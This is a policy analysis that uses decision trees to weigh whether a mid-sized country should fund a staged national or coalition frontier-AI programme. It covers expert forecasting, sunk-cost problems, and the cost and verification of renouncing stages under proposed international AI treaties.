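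Abecassis and colleagues also disagree with Leicht about the value of a failed frontier attempt. They write that the investment "is not all-or-nothing", because it would still leave trained people, datasets and computing infrastructure. Leicht thinks a project that misses the frontier would not have been worth pursuing as a response to a cut-off. Valuing second place highly makes it harder to justify trying for first. In the earlier two-stage example, a follower worth 60 raises the break-even probability of the main attempt from 33% to 100/(300 − 60), or 42%.

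### Is the last stage closing?

Leading laboratories now use their own models to do AI research. If this speeds up their work, and others cannot use the same models, a country that starts late may never catch up. Leicht notes that Anthropic has already limited the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. Abecassis and colleagues also expect the gap to grow if AI systems come to match the best human researchers.

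The strongest evidence for a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its central finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the increase to AI doing research, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the case. The increase is also much clearer when the data include unreleased models, which a foreign government cannot buy.

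OpenAI's agents help much more with some research tasks than with others. In October they completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. A new national team would find the monitoring useful but would still need experienced engineers for much of the other work.

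These agents are expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, the 3,000 technical staff in Leicht's plan would use $1.8 billion worth over 250 working days, or $2.7 billion over 18 months, close to the $3 billion Leicht allowed. The actual total would probably be higher, because the heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day, which raises the average above the median.

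METR also measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. The tasks are mostly software tasks with answers a computer can check. Models did worse when METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff considered none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If choosing what to study remains a human skill, a coalition that hires good research leaders still has a chance.

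Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such tests greatly overstate what AI does in real laboratories. A projection based on test scores gave the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate, 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's internal data. Naam discusses the objection that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be far ahead. Part of the discrepancy may also come from the scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so doublings of the horizon do not all represent equal progress.

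For a late entrant, access to the agents matters more than how much they speed up research. A developer as far behind as Meta was in February 2026 has to gain 25.5 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index to catch up in two years, while the leaders gain 14. If AI doubles only the leaders' speed, to 28 points a year, the gap grows. If AI doubles both speeds, the follower gains 51 points a year and catches up in one year.

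The short lag of open-weight models in 2026 suggests that followers have shared in the gains so far. Researchers who change jobs take methods with them, and Leicht thinks that few secrets last long as a result. Falling prices also let a follower run last year's agents in large numbers. But the measured lag compares only public models, so it would not show a growing gap between followers and the leaders' unreleased systems. Hiring may also spread less knowledge in future.

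A shortage of computing power could still slow the leaders down. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three steps: better models do more research work, more work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. A doubling of speed without a shortage of chips rules out the view that computing power is already a tight limit, but Davidson thinks it could become one later. The leaders would then gain less from their extra agents, and a coalition's odds would depend more on how many chips it had.

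The tree can represent this uncertainty as a chance event before the frontier attempt. Suppose the chance of success is 25% if followers can use good agents and 3% if they cannot, and that both cases are equally likely. The average is 14%, so a government that needs at least 15% should not commit today. If it can find out which case holds before it pays for the attempt, it should keep the option open and go ahead only if followers can use good agents.

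### Turning opinions into odds

Leicht, Abecassis and colleagues and *Against Comparative Advantage* give no numerical odds for any stage. "Exceedingly unlikely" could mean 5% or 0.1%, and "can feasibly" could mean 20% or 80%. They also have different targets in mind, since Abecassis and colleagues would settle for results "at or near the frontier" while Leicht would not. To make such judgements usable in a tree, an analyst has to ask about one stage at a time and define success so that nobody can dispute the answer later. For example:

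| Stage | Question to put to each expert |
|---|---|
| Talent | If the government funds a team of 100, will it complete a run of 10²⁴ operations on rented chips within a year? |
| Compute | If so, will the team have 20,000 current chips working on one job within two years of ordering them? |
| Base model | If so, will its first model trained from scratch be less than twelve months behind the leaders on a named index? |
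| Frontier attempt | If so, will one of its models rank first on that index within a further two years? |

Experts answer each question assuming that the previous stage succeeded, so their answers are the conditional odds used in the recursion. They should also know the budget and whether chip exports continue. Otherwise, two experts may imagine different circumstances and give different odds for the same programme.

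A poor survey can be worse than none if officials trust it. METR (2026) argued that a survey Anthropic used in a risk report had too few respondents, questions that were not specific enough and a framing that could affect the answers. In earlier research, METR had also found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Answers are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

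Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, is a good model for the format, although the forecast is not about national programmes. In January Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. By March one model had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the median, but it comes from a new and harder set of tasks. Forecasters who name a measure should therefore also state what happens if the measure changes.

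A standard way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the probability the expert gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An expert who gave 10% to something that did not happen scores 0.01, and one who gave 40% scores 0.16. If the event had happened, their scores would have been 0.81 and 0.36. An expert who believes the chance is q and reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is lowest when p equals q, so exaggerating makes the expected score worse.

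The result of a frontier attempt may not be known for four years, which is too late to help with the decision. An analyst can score the same experts on related questions that resolve sooner, such as whether South Korea chooses its two finalists by the end of February 2027, or whether the first European gigafactory contract is signed by a given date. A poor score is a reason to give an expert's odds less weight, though a good score does not prove that the expert can judge a frontier attempt.

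Using several experts guards against one person's mistake, but the result depends on how their answers are combined. If three experts put the chance of success at 2%, 10% and 40%, the simple average is 17%. Another common method averages the logarithms of the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and gives 10%. A government with a break-even probability of 15% would go ahead only if it used the simple average.

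Averaging the experts' estimates separately for each stage causes a less obvious error. Suppose an optimist gives each of two successive stages a 90% chance, a pessimist gives each 10%, and the government trusts both equally. The optimist's chance of passing both stages is 81% and the pessimist's is 1%, an average of 41%. Averaging stage by stage gives 50% for each stage and only 25% overall, because it ignores that success at the first stage is evidence for the optimist's view. After that success, the optimist should get nine times the pessimist's weight, so the chance of passing the second stage should be 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%, or 82%. An analyst can avoid the error by recording each expert's full set of answers and updating the weight on each expert after every stage.

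## A worked tree with uncertain odds

The tree in this section combines the four stages for a mid-sized economy that prepares on its own and then joins a coalition for the frontier attempt. Amounts are in billions of dollars, without discounting. The payoff is an assumption, and the other inputs are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic clear.

| Stage | Cost | Odds of success | What success brings |
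|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 1 | 70% | The right to pay for compute |
| Compute | 4 | 70% | The right to pay for a base model |
| Base model | 1 | 80% | A model worth 3, and the right to attempt the frontier |
| Frontier attempt | 60 | 10% | 1,000, on top of the 3 |

The $60 billion is 12% of Leicht's $500 billion budget. In this tree, the programme ends at the first failure, and a team or cluster without a model is worth nothing, which is slightly too pessimistic.

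The payoff of 1,000 has to include everything the country would gain from a frontier model. Part of this would be a share in the laboratory, which Leicht proposes that the governments own, as European states did with the aircraft maker Airbus. But a 12% share would be worth 1,000 only if the laboratory were worth $8.3 trillion, so most of the payoff must come from security and economic benefits that are hard to price. The cost of staying at the frontier must also be subtracted, because Leicht expects a first frontier model to help for only "about three months". If the country paid 200 in total towards later models, the payoff would be 800.

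### Solving it backwards

The recursion starts at the last decision:

- The right to attempt the frontier is worth 0.10 × 1,000 − 60 = 40.
- Before the base model, the programme is worth 0.80 × (40 + 3) − 1 = 33.4. The 3 is added because the country keeps its base model whether or not the attempt succeeds.
- Before compute, it is worth 0.70 × 33.4 − 4 = 19.4.
- At the start, it is worth 0.70 × 19.4 − 1 = 12.6.

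The government should therefore begin, and it should continue after each success. The average of 12.6 conceals very different outcomes:

| What happens | Probability | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| Talent stage fails | 30% | −1 |
| Compute stage fails | 21% | −5 |
| Base model fails | 9.8% | −6 |
| Frontier attempt fails | 35.3% | −63 |
| Frontier attempt succeeds | 3.9% | +937 |

The programme loses money 96% of the time, and more than a third of the time it loses 63. A government that could make many such bets might decide based on the average outcome, but one that can make only a single bet of this size could reasonably refuse it.

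### Varying the last odds

At 5%, the frontier attempt would lose 10 on average, so the government would not go ahead with it. The first three stages would then return only a base model worth 3, which would not cover their cost, so the programme should not begin. The threshold is about 6.8%. Above it, each extra percentage point adds 3.9 to the programme's value.

| Odds of the frontier attempt | Value of the attempt | Value at the start |
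|---|---|---|
| 4% | Not worth making | Do not begin |
| 5% | Not worth making | Do not begin |
| 6.8% | 8 | 0 |
| 8% | 20 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 40 | 12.6 |
| 17% | 110 | 40 |
| 20% | 140 | 52 |
| 43% | 370 | 142 |

The threshold lies within the range of 4% to 43% that track records allow, so the same evidence can support a programme worth 142 or no programme at all. The value depends heavily on whether the country must reach parity once or hold it for a year to gain the 1,000. The record of the ten companies suggests a 17% chance of reaching parity once, which gives a value of 40, and an 8% chance of holding it for a year, which gives a value below 5.

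The threshold also falls as the programme advances, because money already spent no longer counts. It is 6.8% at the start, 6.5% before compute and 6.0% before the frontier attempt. If a government finishes its base model and then learns its odds are 6.3%, it should make the attempt, even though it would not have started the programme if it had known this at the start.

### What learning is worth

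Suppose the odds of the frontier attempt are equally likely to be 5% or 20%. The average is 12.5%, and the programme's value depends on when the government finds out which figure is right:

| When the government learns the true odds | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Never | 22.4 |
| Just before the frontier attempt | 24.3 |
| After the talent stage | 25.4 |
| Before the programme begins | 25.9 |

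Knowing the odds just before the attempt is worth 5 at that point, because half the time it saves the government from an attempt that would lose 10 on average. Valued from the start of the programme, it is worth only about 2, because the programme reaches that decision 39% of the time. Knowing the odds at the start is worth 3.5, because the government also avoids paying for talent and compute when the odds are 5%. Finding out before the base model is built is worth no more than finding out after, because the government would build that model in either case, since it costs 1 and returns 2.4 on average.

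These figures are for perfect information. Suppose instead that a test before the frontier attempt points to the true odds 80% of the time. The government should then put its odds at 17% after a good result and 8% after a bad one. Both are above the 6% threshold, so it would go ahead either way, and the test is worth nothing. To change the decision, the test would have to be right more than 93% of the time. A base model's scores probably could not predict the result of a frontier attempt that well.

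The required accuracy is so high because wrongly giving up loses far more than wrongly going ahead. An attempt at odds of 5% loses 10 on average, while giving up at odds of 20% forfeits 140. With a payoff of 600 instead of 1,000, the decision would be closer and information would matter more. The programme would be worth 2.8 with no further information and 8.6 if the government learned the true odds before the attempt. Even a test that is 80% accurate would then be worth 6 at the moment of decision. Before paying for studies, a government should therefore check whether any plausible result would change what it does.

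### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows the effect of halving and doubling each input of the original tree, one at a time, and ranks the inputs by the size of the effect. Odds of 70% or 80% cannot double, so they rise to 100% instead. A zero means that the government should not begin.

| Input | Original figure | Value at the start if halved | Value at the start if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
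| Frontier odds | 10% | 0 | 51.8 |
| Frontier payoff | 1,000 | 0 | 51.8 |
| Frontier cost | 60 | 24.3 | 0 |
| Compute odds | 70% | 4.4 | 19.6 |
| Base-model odds | 80% | 4.1 | 16.8 |
| Talent odds | 70% | 5.8 | 18.4 |
| Compute cost | 4 | 14.0 | 9.8 |
| Fallback value | 3 | 12.0 | 13.7 |
| Talent cost | 1 | 13.1 | 11.6 |
| Base-model cost | 1 | 12.8 | 12.1 |

The same proportional change in the frontier odds or the payoff has the same effect, because only their product enters the calculation. The payoff has to be at least about 680 for the programme to be worth starting. Nobody has a record from which to estimate it, so a finance ministry that accepts a payoff of 1,000 without questioning it has in effect approved the programme. Analysts can best estimate the costs of people and of a base model, but these hardly affect the result.

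The frontier cost can rise to 92 before the programme stops being worth starting. At a 12% share, that means a coalition budget of about $770 billion. Brookings expects five American companies to invest more than $700 billion in capital in 2026 alone, so a budget that size would not be extravagant by the leaders' standards.

Past projects suggest that costs will exceed the plan. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) reports that, across 2,062 investment projects, costs averaged 39% over the estimate and benefits 6% under. The average cost overrun ranged from 24% for roads to 96% for dams. If every cost in the tree rose by 39% and every benefit fell by 6%, the programme would be worth −0.7 and should not begin. The dataset contains no AI programmes, and chips may be easier to price than dams. But the paper also describes a selection effect that applies to any approval process,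 in which the projects with the best estimates tend to be those with the largest errors in their favour. A tree with a small positive value therefore deserves suspicion.

Ranges for the inputs are likely to be too narrow as well. In a study cited in the same paper, finance chiefs of large American companies gave ranges they believed had an 80% chance of containing the next year's stock-market return. The actual return fell outside the range 67% of the time.

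Delay lowers the programme's value, whether it raises the budget or postpones the payoff. If starting six months later added $100 billion to the coalition's budget, as Leicht told 80,000 Hours, the country's share would rise from 60 to 72 and the programme's value would fall from 12.6 to 7.9. If the government waited until the budget reached $1 trillion, the share would be 120 and the government should not begin. If the programme started on time but the payoff arrived two years late, discounting the payoff at 4% a year would reduce the programme's value to 9.6.

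A late data centre has a small direct cost by comparison. The Carnegie Endowment put the cost of a year's delay to a 100-megawatt site at over $500 million, and the compute budget of 4 would pay for a site of similar size, roughly 90 megawatts. Adding 0.5 to the compute cost lowers the programme's value by 0.35, slightly less than a fall of a tenth of a percentage point in the frontier odds would. If a late site matters, it is because the leaders advance while the team waits.

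### When the stages are connected

If experts give odds for each stage without assuming that the earlier ones succeeded, using their answers as conditional odds can seriously undervalue the programme.

Suppose that half of all programmes are strong and half are weak, and that nobody can tell them apart at the start:

| Type of programme | Talent | Compute | Base model | Frontier attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
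| Strong | 90% | 90% | 95% | 18% |
| Weak | 50% | 50% | 65% | 2% |
| Average | 70% | 70% | 80% | 10% |

The average odds match the original tree, but success at one stage is now evidence that the programme is strong. After three successes, the chance that it is strong rises from 50% to 83%, and the frontier attempt's chance of success is about 15% instead of 10%. Later stages are also more likely to succeed once the first has. The programme is worth 40 at the start, more than three times its value in the original tree. But if the experts' 10% already assumed that the first three stages had succeeded, this adjustment would count the same evidence twice.

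Oil companies face a related problem when they drill several wells in one area. *Optimal Sequential Exploration* (Bickel and Smith, 2006) works through a simplified version of a client's plan with six possible wells. Each well would lose money on average if drilled alone, and drilling all six regardless of the results would lose about $10 million. But oil at one site made oil at most of the others more likely. The sixth well had an 18% chance of success on its own and a 31% chance if the third had succeeded. The best plan, worth $14.4 million, was to drill the third well first, stop if it was dry, and otherwise base later choices on the results.

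The best order followed no simple rule, so the earlier rule for ordering independent tasks does not apply here. The company would never drill the well with the highest chance of success, 83%, because it lost money on average and its result revealed nothing about the others. Raising the value of success at the fifth well from $40 million to $41 million changed the best well to drill first from the third to the second.

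Each well can earn money, but an AI programme's main prize comes only at the end, so drilling several wells is more like funding several teams. Smith and Thompson (2006) show that the chance to learn and stop can make it worthwhile to choose highly correlated prospects, although these also make large losses more likely. A government that funds similar teams one after another learns more from the first failure than one that funds very different teams. But funding teams in sequence loses time, which matters if the government is chasing the leaders.

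A good result can also lower the odds of the next stage. If a successful base model prompted Washington to restrict chip exports and the frontier odds fell from 10% to 7%, the programme would be worth only 0.8.

The frontier odds and the payoff may be connected too. If catching up turns out to be easy, other countries will probably do it as well, and a frontier model will give less of an advantage. Suppose odds of 20% come with a payoff of 500, and odds of 5% with a payoff of 1,500. The averages are still 12.5% and 1,000, but the programme's value falls from 22.4 to 7.7, a drop that analysts will miss if they vary one input at a time.

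### When a government does not stop

All these values depend on the government stopping when it should. If it committed at the start to paying for every stage, it would spend 66 whatever happened, and the original programme would be worth −25.6 instead of 12.6. The right to stop after a failure is therefore worth about 38, far more than the 2 to 3.5 gained from learning the frontier odds.

Even a less stubborn government can lose the benefit. If, after any failed stage, there is at least about a one-in-three chance that it pays for all the remaining stages anyway and gets nothing for them, the programme is not worth starting.

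The United States has a law, the Nunn-McCurdy Act, designed to force such decisions on its weapons programmes. A "critical" breach occurs when a programme's unit cost rises 25% above its current baseline or 50% above its original one. Since 2009, the defence secretary has had to terminate a programme after a critical breach unless he or she certifies, among other things, that it is essential to national security and that no cheaper alternative would do. The department has 60 days to certify the programme or terminate it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025).

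Termination has been rare. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) counted 74 breaches by 47 programmes between 1997 and 2009, of which 39 were critical. The defence department refused to recertify a naval missile-defence programme and a reconnaissance helicopter. The helicopter was the only one it refused among the 18 programmes that breached more than once. At least five other programmes ended, but GAO could not tell whether their breaches were the reason. POGO's *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from an advocacy group, counted four terminations under the act among 37 programmes that had breached since 2007. More recently, the defence secretary recertified the Sentinel missile after its cost had risen by 81%.

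These counts are not a direct test of the one-in-three chance, because many of the breaches were too small to require a decision on termination, and a programme can be worth finishing at a higher price. They do show that a legal duty to stop has little force when the department running the programme can certify its own exception. Timing weakens the duty further, since GAO found that nearly 40% of breaches came after the decision to begin production, when there were fewer ways left to restructure a programme. The equivalent check on an AI programme should come before the payment of 60, not during the attempt.

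Britain's HS2 railway shows how hard it is to tell whether continuing a project is stubborn or sensible. The National Audit Office's *DfT makes progress but must get reset of HS2 right this time* puts spending on the line at £46.8 billion by March 2026. In May, the government decided to finish the section from London to the West Midlands, at a total cost of £88–103 billion. According to the Department for Transport's *High Speed 2 (HS2) Phase 1* (2026), continuing probably brings more than £1.50 of benefits for each further pound spent, compared with cancelling. If the department had known today's costs when it ordered construction in 2020, the figure would have been £0.30–0.40. Both calculations can be right, because the first leaves out money already spent. Cancelling the line now might therefore be a mistake, even though, on these figures, starting it was one.

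Part of the case for finishing HS2 is that cancelling is expensive, since the government would have to leave the sites safe and lawful. An AI programme may also have exit costs, such as penalties on chip orders and leases, or the money that members would forfeit by leaving Leicht's coalition. If stopping before the frontier attempt cost 10, a government that learned its odds were 5% would lose 10 whether it stopped or went on. Learning the odds would then add no value, and the programme's value would fall from 24.3 back to 22.4. An analyst should include exit costs in the tree from the start and get the estimate from someone other than the project's managers, who have a reason to make stopping look expensive.

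People who study these failures disagree about the cause. *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure* (2013) attributes them partly to loss aversion, because quitting makes a loss certain while continuing leaves some hope of success, and partly to political interests and officials' need to justify earlier decisions. The essayist Gwern argues that the convincing examples involve organisations rather than individuals, and that psychology is probably not the main cause. Some managers create the problem on purpose. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* quotes the film director Elia Kazan, who spent a studio's money quickly so that its head could not afford to cancel the film. A ministry could do the same with a large non-refundable deposit on chips.

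If organisations are the main problem, warning officials about sunk costs will achieve little, and who makes the decision matters more. The Institute for Fiscal Studies notes that two failing British projects, a large one in the National Health Service and London's Garden Bridge, ended only when a new administration that had played no part in the earlier decisions took over.

Public bodies can stop projects without waiting for an election. At ARPA-E, the American agency that funds high-risk energy research, staff may abandon, shrink or extend their projects. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) used the agency's internal data and found that staff often made changes, responding more to poor performance than to good. Ending one project among many is easier than ending a national programme that a minister has promised to complete. A government could fund several teams in the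 early stages, as ARPA-E does, but the frontier attempt is a single payment of 60. Before that decision, the government could publish the minimum odds it would accept, and it could give the final vote to people who did not approve the earlier stages.

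## Where renunciation would cut the tree

When a government renounces a stage, other countries will want to check that it keeps its word. How much the government gives up, and how hard its promise is to check, depend on where that stage falls in the decision tree.

The most detailed proposal for such promises comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, a halt that could last for decades. (David Abecassis is not the Adrien Abecassis of the Oxford memo.) The draft restricts people, chips and training runs together,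 but a country could also promise to give up only one of them.

### Four possible cuts

A promise about people would ban certain research. The draft prohibits work that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect, but a country could still own chips and run existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could monitor compliance by interviewing them, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. However, a few researchers working on an idea are much harder to detect than a data centre. Resuming the work would also be slow, because a team with no work disperses. In the worked tree, a country that disbands its team after finishing a base model would have to repeat the talent stage, at a cost of 1 and with a 70% chance of success. Its right to attempt the frontier would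 then be worth 27 instead of 40, even if the promise had lapsed.

A country that gives up large chip clusters keeps its researchers, who could work on small experiments or rent computing abroad. If the cluster is big, a breach is easier to detect here than in any other case. Scher and colleagues think 100,000 H100 chips are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their draft lets countries keep their chips, but any cluster above 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be at a declared site that inspectors can visit.

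Rebuilding a cluster takes from a few months to two years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest build of a frontier data centre took about four months and that the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale one would take 12, while Leicht allows 18 to 24 months. If the world had also dismantled its chip factories, Scher and colleagues think rebuilding might take a decade or more. In the tree, a country with a base model but no cluster would have to spend 4 again for a 70% chance of getting one, which lowers the value of its frontier option from 40 to 24.

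If a country renounces only training runs above a certain size, it keeps its team and its chips, which it can use to run models and do smaller training runs. Checking this promise requires access to the data centre. Power use and network traffic provide some clues from outside, but Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need some combination of cameras, monitoring devices on the chips and visits. The country could return to large runs quickly, since a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about three months on 20,000 Blackwell chips.

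A lower limit on training runs is harder to police. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. On the same assumptions, 100 chips would need about four months, and 1,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in that time. Inspectors would therefore struggle to find the cluster needed for a secret run just above 10²⁴, whereas a run of 10²⁶ would need about 10,000 chips to finish in four months.

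The narrowest promise gives up only the frontier attempt. The country can go on training base models, but someone has to decide when a large one counts as a frontier attempt. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that a limit on ability would be ideal, but nobody knows what a model can do until it has been trained. The 3 million chips in Leicht's plan would be impossible to hide, but the final run may be small enough to pass for something else.

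In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield argues that a national project could hide the start of a frontier run more easily than a joint one, because the members of a joint project have to tell each other when the run will happen, how long it will last and how much computing it will use. If a middle power needs a coalition to reach the frontier, its promise not to try is therefore easier to check than the same promise from the United States or China.

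### What the promise costs at each date

In the worked tree, the price of renouncing the frontier attempt more than triples as the programme advances (all values are in billions of dollars):

| When the country makes the promise | Value with the frontier attempt | Value without it | Price of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme starts | 12.6 | 0 | 12.6 |
| Once talent is in place | 19.4 | 0 | 19.4 |
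| Once chips are in place | 33.4 | 1.4 | 32.0 |
| Once a base model exists | 43.0 | 3.0 | 40.0 |

The price rises because each success removes a risk and leaves fewer stages to pay for. At the start, the country has only a 39% chance of reaching the frontier decision and must pay for three stages first. Once the talent stage succeeds, the country has spent 1 and no longer faces that stage's 30% chance of failure, so the price becomes (12.6 + 1) / 0.7 = 19.4. The last increase, from 32.0 to 40.0, comes only from the base model's 80% chance of success, because the country would pay for that model with or without the frontier attempt.

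The price falls to zero if a stage fails, so a government cannot expect to profit by delaying its promise. If it pays 1 for the talent stage, it has a 70% chance of holding an option worth 19.4, which is worth the same 12.6 on average after subtracting that payment. The country buying the promise does worse by waiting. If it pays 40 once a base model exists, and nothing if the programme fails before then, its expected payment is 15.7. The extra 3.1 is the programme's average spending on people and chips minus the average value of the base model they produce.

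A promise to forgo the frontier attempt can also make the earlier stages not worth pursuing. Without that attempt, the base-model stage is worth 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4. The compute stage is then worth 0.7 × 1.4 − 4 = −3.0, so the government should not buy the chips, and without them the team cannot train a base model. The promise therefore ends the whole programme if it is made before the chips arrive, but if it is made afterwards, the country still builds a base model.

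If the country renounces the frontier attempt, the earlier stages are worth paying for only if a base model is valuable in itself. The model must be worth at least 8.4 to justify buying the chips and about 11 to justify starting the programme. In the earlier insurance example, a national model for sensitive work was worth 4 a year, so its total value would pass 11 in less than three years. A more valuable base model can also make renunciation more expensive. If the model is worth 12, renouncing the frontier attempt at the start costs 15.7 instead of 12.6, because the country would still pay for the first three stages instead of saving that money.

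With the original inputs, the other cuts lose almost the same amount of value. Giving up people or clusters before the programme starts loses 12.6. Once the chips are in place, giving up all large training runs loses 33.4, compared with 32.0 for giving up the frontier attempt alone. Negotiators could therefore choose the cut that is easiest to check. If a base model is worth 12, however, giving up all large training runs at that date loses 40.6, while giving up only the frontier attempt still loses 32.0.

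These figures assume that a country that refuses to sign can carry on as before. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make that difficult, because it sets a presumption against selling AI chips to non-members. Suppose this lowered a non-member's chance of success at the compute stage from 70% to 20%. Once it had a team, holding out would be worth only 0.2 × 33.4 − 4 = 2.7, so it would lose 2.7 by signing instead of 19.4. A country whose chips had already arrived would be in a much stronger position.

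A right to withdraw also reduces what a country gives up by renouncing. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation sets the conditions for relaxing the limits. Members could leave in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice, a period based on how fast an outsider could build a data centre. That notice period would hardly constrain a country that had kept its team and chips, but one that had given up its clusters might need two years to rebuild them, and so would be held back for much longer than the treaty required.

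How much the country loses from a temporary promise depends mostly on what the leaders do in the meantime. If they advance enough in a year to lower the country's odds from 10% to 8%, a one-year pause after the base model halves the value of the frontier attempt, from 40 to 20. If the leaders also stop and the odds stay at 10%, the country loses only a year's benefits.

### Fixed and relative limits

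Under a fixed limit, such as 10²⁵ operations, a developer can build a more capable system every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate that it falls to a sixth, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range from a third to a sixtieth.

| Computing needed for a given ability after one year | Time until 10²⁵ operations buy what 10²⁶ buy today |
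|---|---|
| A third | 25 months |
| A sixth | 15 months |
| A sixtieth | 7 months |

A fixed compute limit mainly delays a country that wants a model of fixed ability. If it has access to the same methods as everyone else, it can promise to stay below 10²⁵ operations and still get a model like today's best within about two years. If the country wants parity with the leaders, the same promise may remove the whole frontier branch from its tree, because leaders without a limit will have built better models by then.

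Treaty designers see the same trend as a problem. *The Closing Window* warns that governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and that limits on computing would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip could train a dangerous model. The limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to fall. If it fell to a third of its value each year, the MIRI draft's limit of 16 chips would drop below one chip in about two and a half years. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips, although they acknowledge that banning research is normally a bad idea.

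A relative limit rises as the leaders use more computing. For example, a country might promise never to use more than a tenth of the computing used in the largest training run so far. It could then keep training follower models as the frontier advanced, and would give up only the frontier attempt.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, compared how many models fixed and relative compute thresholds would capture. They forecast that 103–306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, while their median forecast for models within a factor of ten of the largest run was a steady 14–16 a year. A fixed limit would therefore affect a growing number of developers, while a relative one would still apply only to the leaders. Their forecast extrapolates the rapid growth of past training runs. If the leaders keep most of their runs below 10²⁶ operations, as Kaplan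 disclosed for Anthropic's 2026 models, the two counts will diverge more slowly.

A relative limit does not cap ability, so it does little for anyone who fears the models themselves, and a developer outside the agreement can raise everyone's limit by training a larger model. The limit also depends on the size of the largest training run, which laboratories keep secret. If outsiders believe that run used 3 × 10²⁶ operations when it really used 10²⁶, a country that promises to stay below a tenth of the largest run could use almost a third of the true figure.

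Less training compute does not always mean less ability. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, which came out a month earlier, but used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A rule limiting followers to a third of Grok 4's training compute would therefore have allowed OpenAI to match Grok 4's performance.

### What the draft treaty and EU law would remove

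The MIRI draft and the EU's AI Act both use fixed limits, but crossing them has very different consequences:

| Rule | Operations | Consequence above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, new models | 10²² | The developer needs approval and accepts monitoring |
| MIRI draft, further training of existing models | 10²³ | Ban |
| MIRI draft, new models | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The developer has extra safety duties |

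The MIRI limit would remove the base-model stage as well as the frontier attempt. DeepSeek-V3 and Switzerland's Apertus each took more than 10²⁴ operations to train, so the draft would have banned them. Sweden's much smaller GPT-SW3 would have needed approval. MIRI estimates that a training run at the limit costs about a million dollars, so the ban would cover models that almost any government could afford to train.

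Countries could still use models that existed before the treaty, including much larger ones, and train them further with up to 10²³ operations. For a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, that is enough for about 450 billion tokens, more than Sweden used to train GPT-SW3 from scratch. A country could therefore adapt a foreign model to its own language fairly thoroughly, but it could not replace that model if it suspected a backdoor.

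A country that signed would also not know exactly what it had given up, because the head of the treaty's technical body could change the limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk. After thirty days, the change would need the approval of an executive council that would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. A middle power that signed in order to keep its smaller training runs could lose them without a vote.

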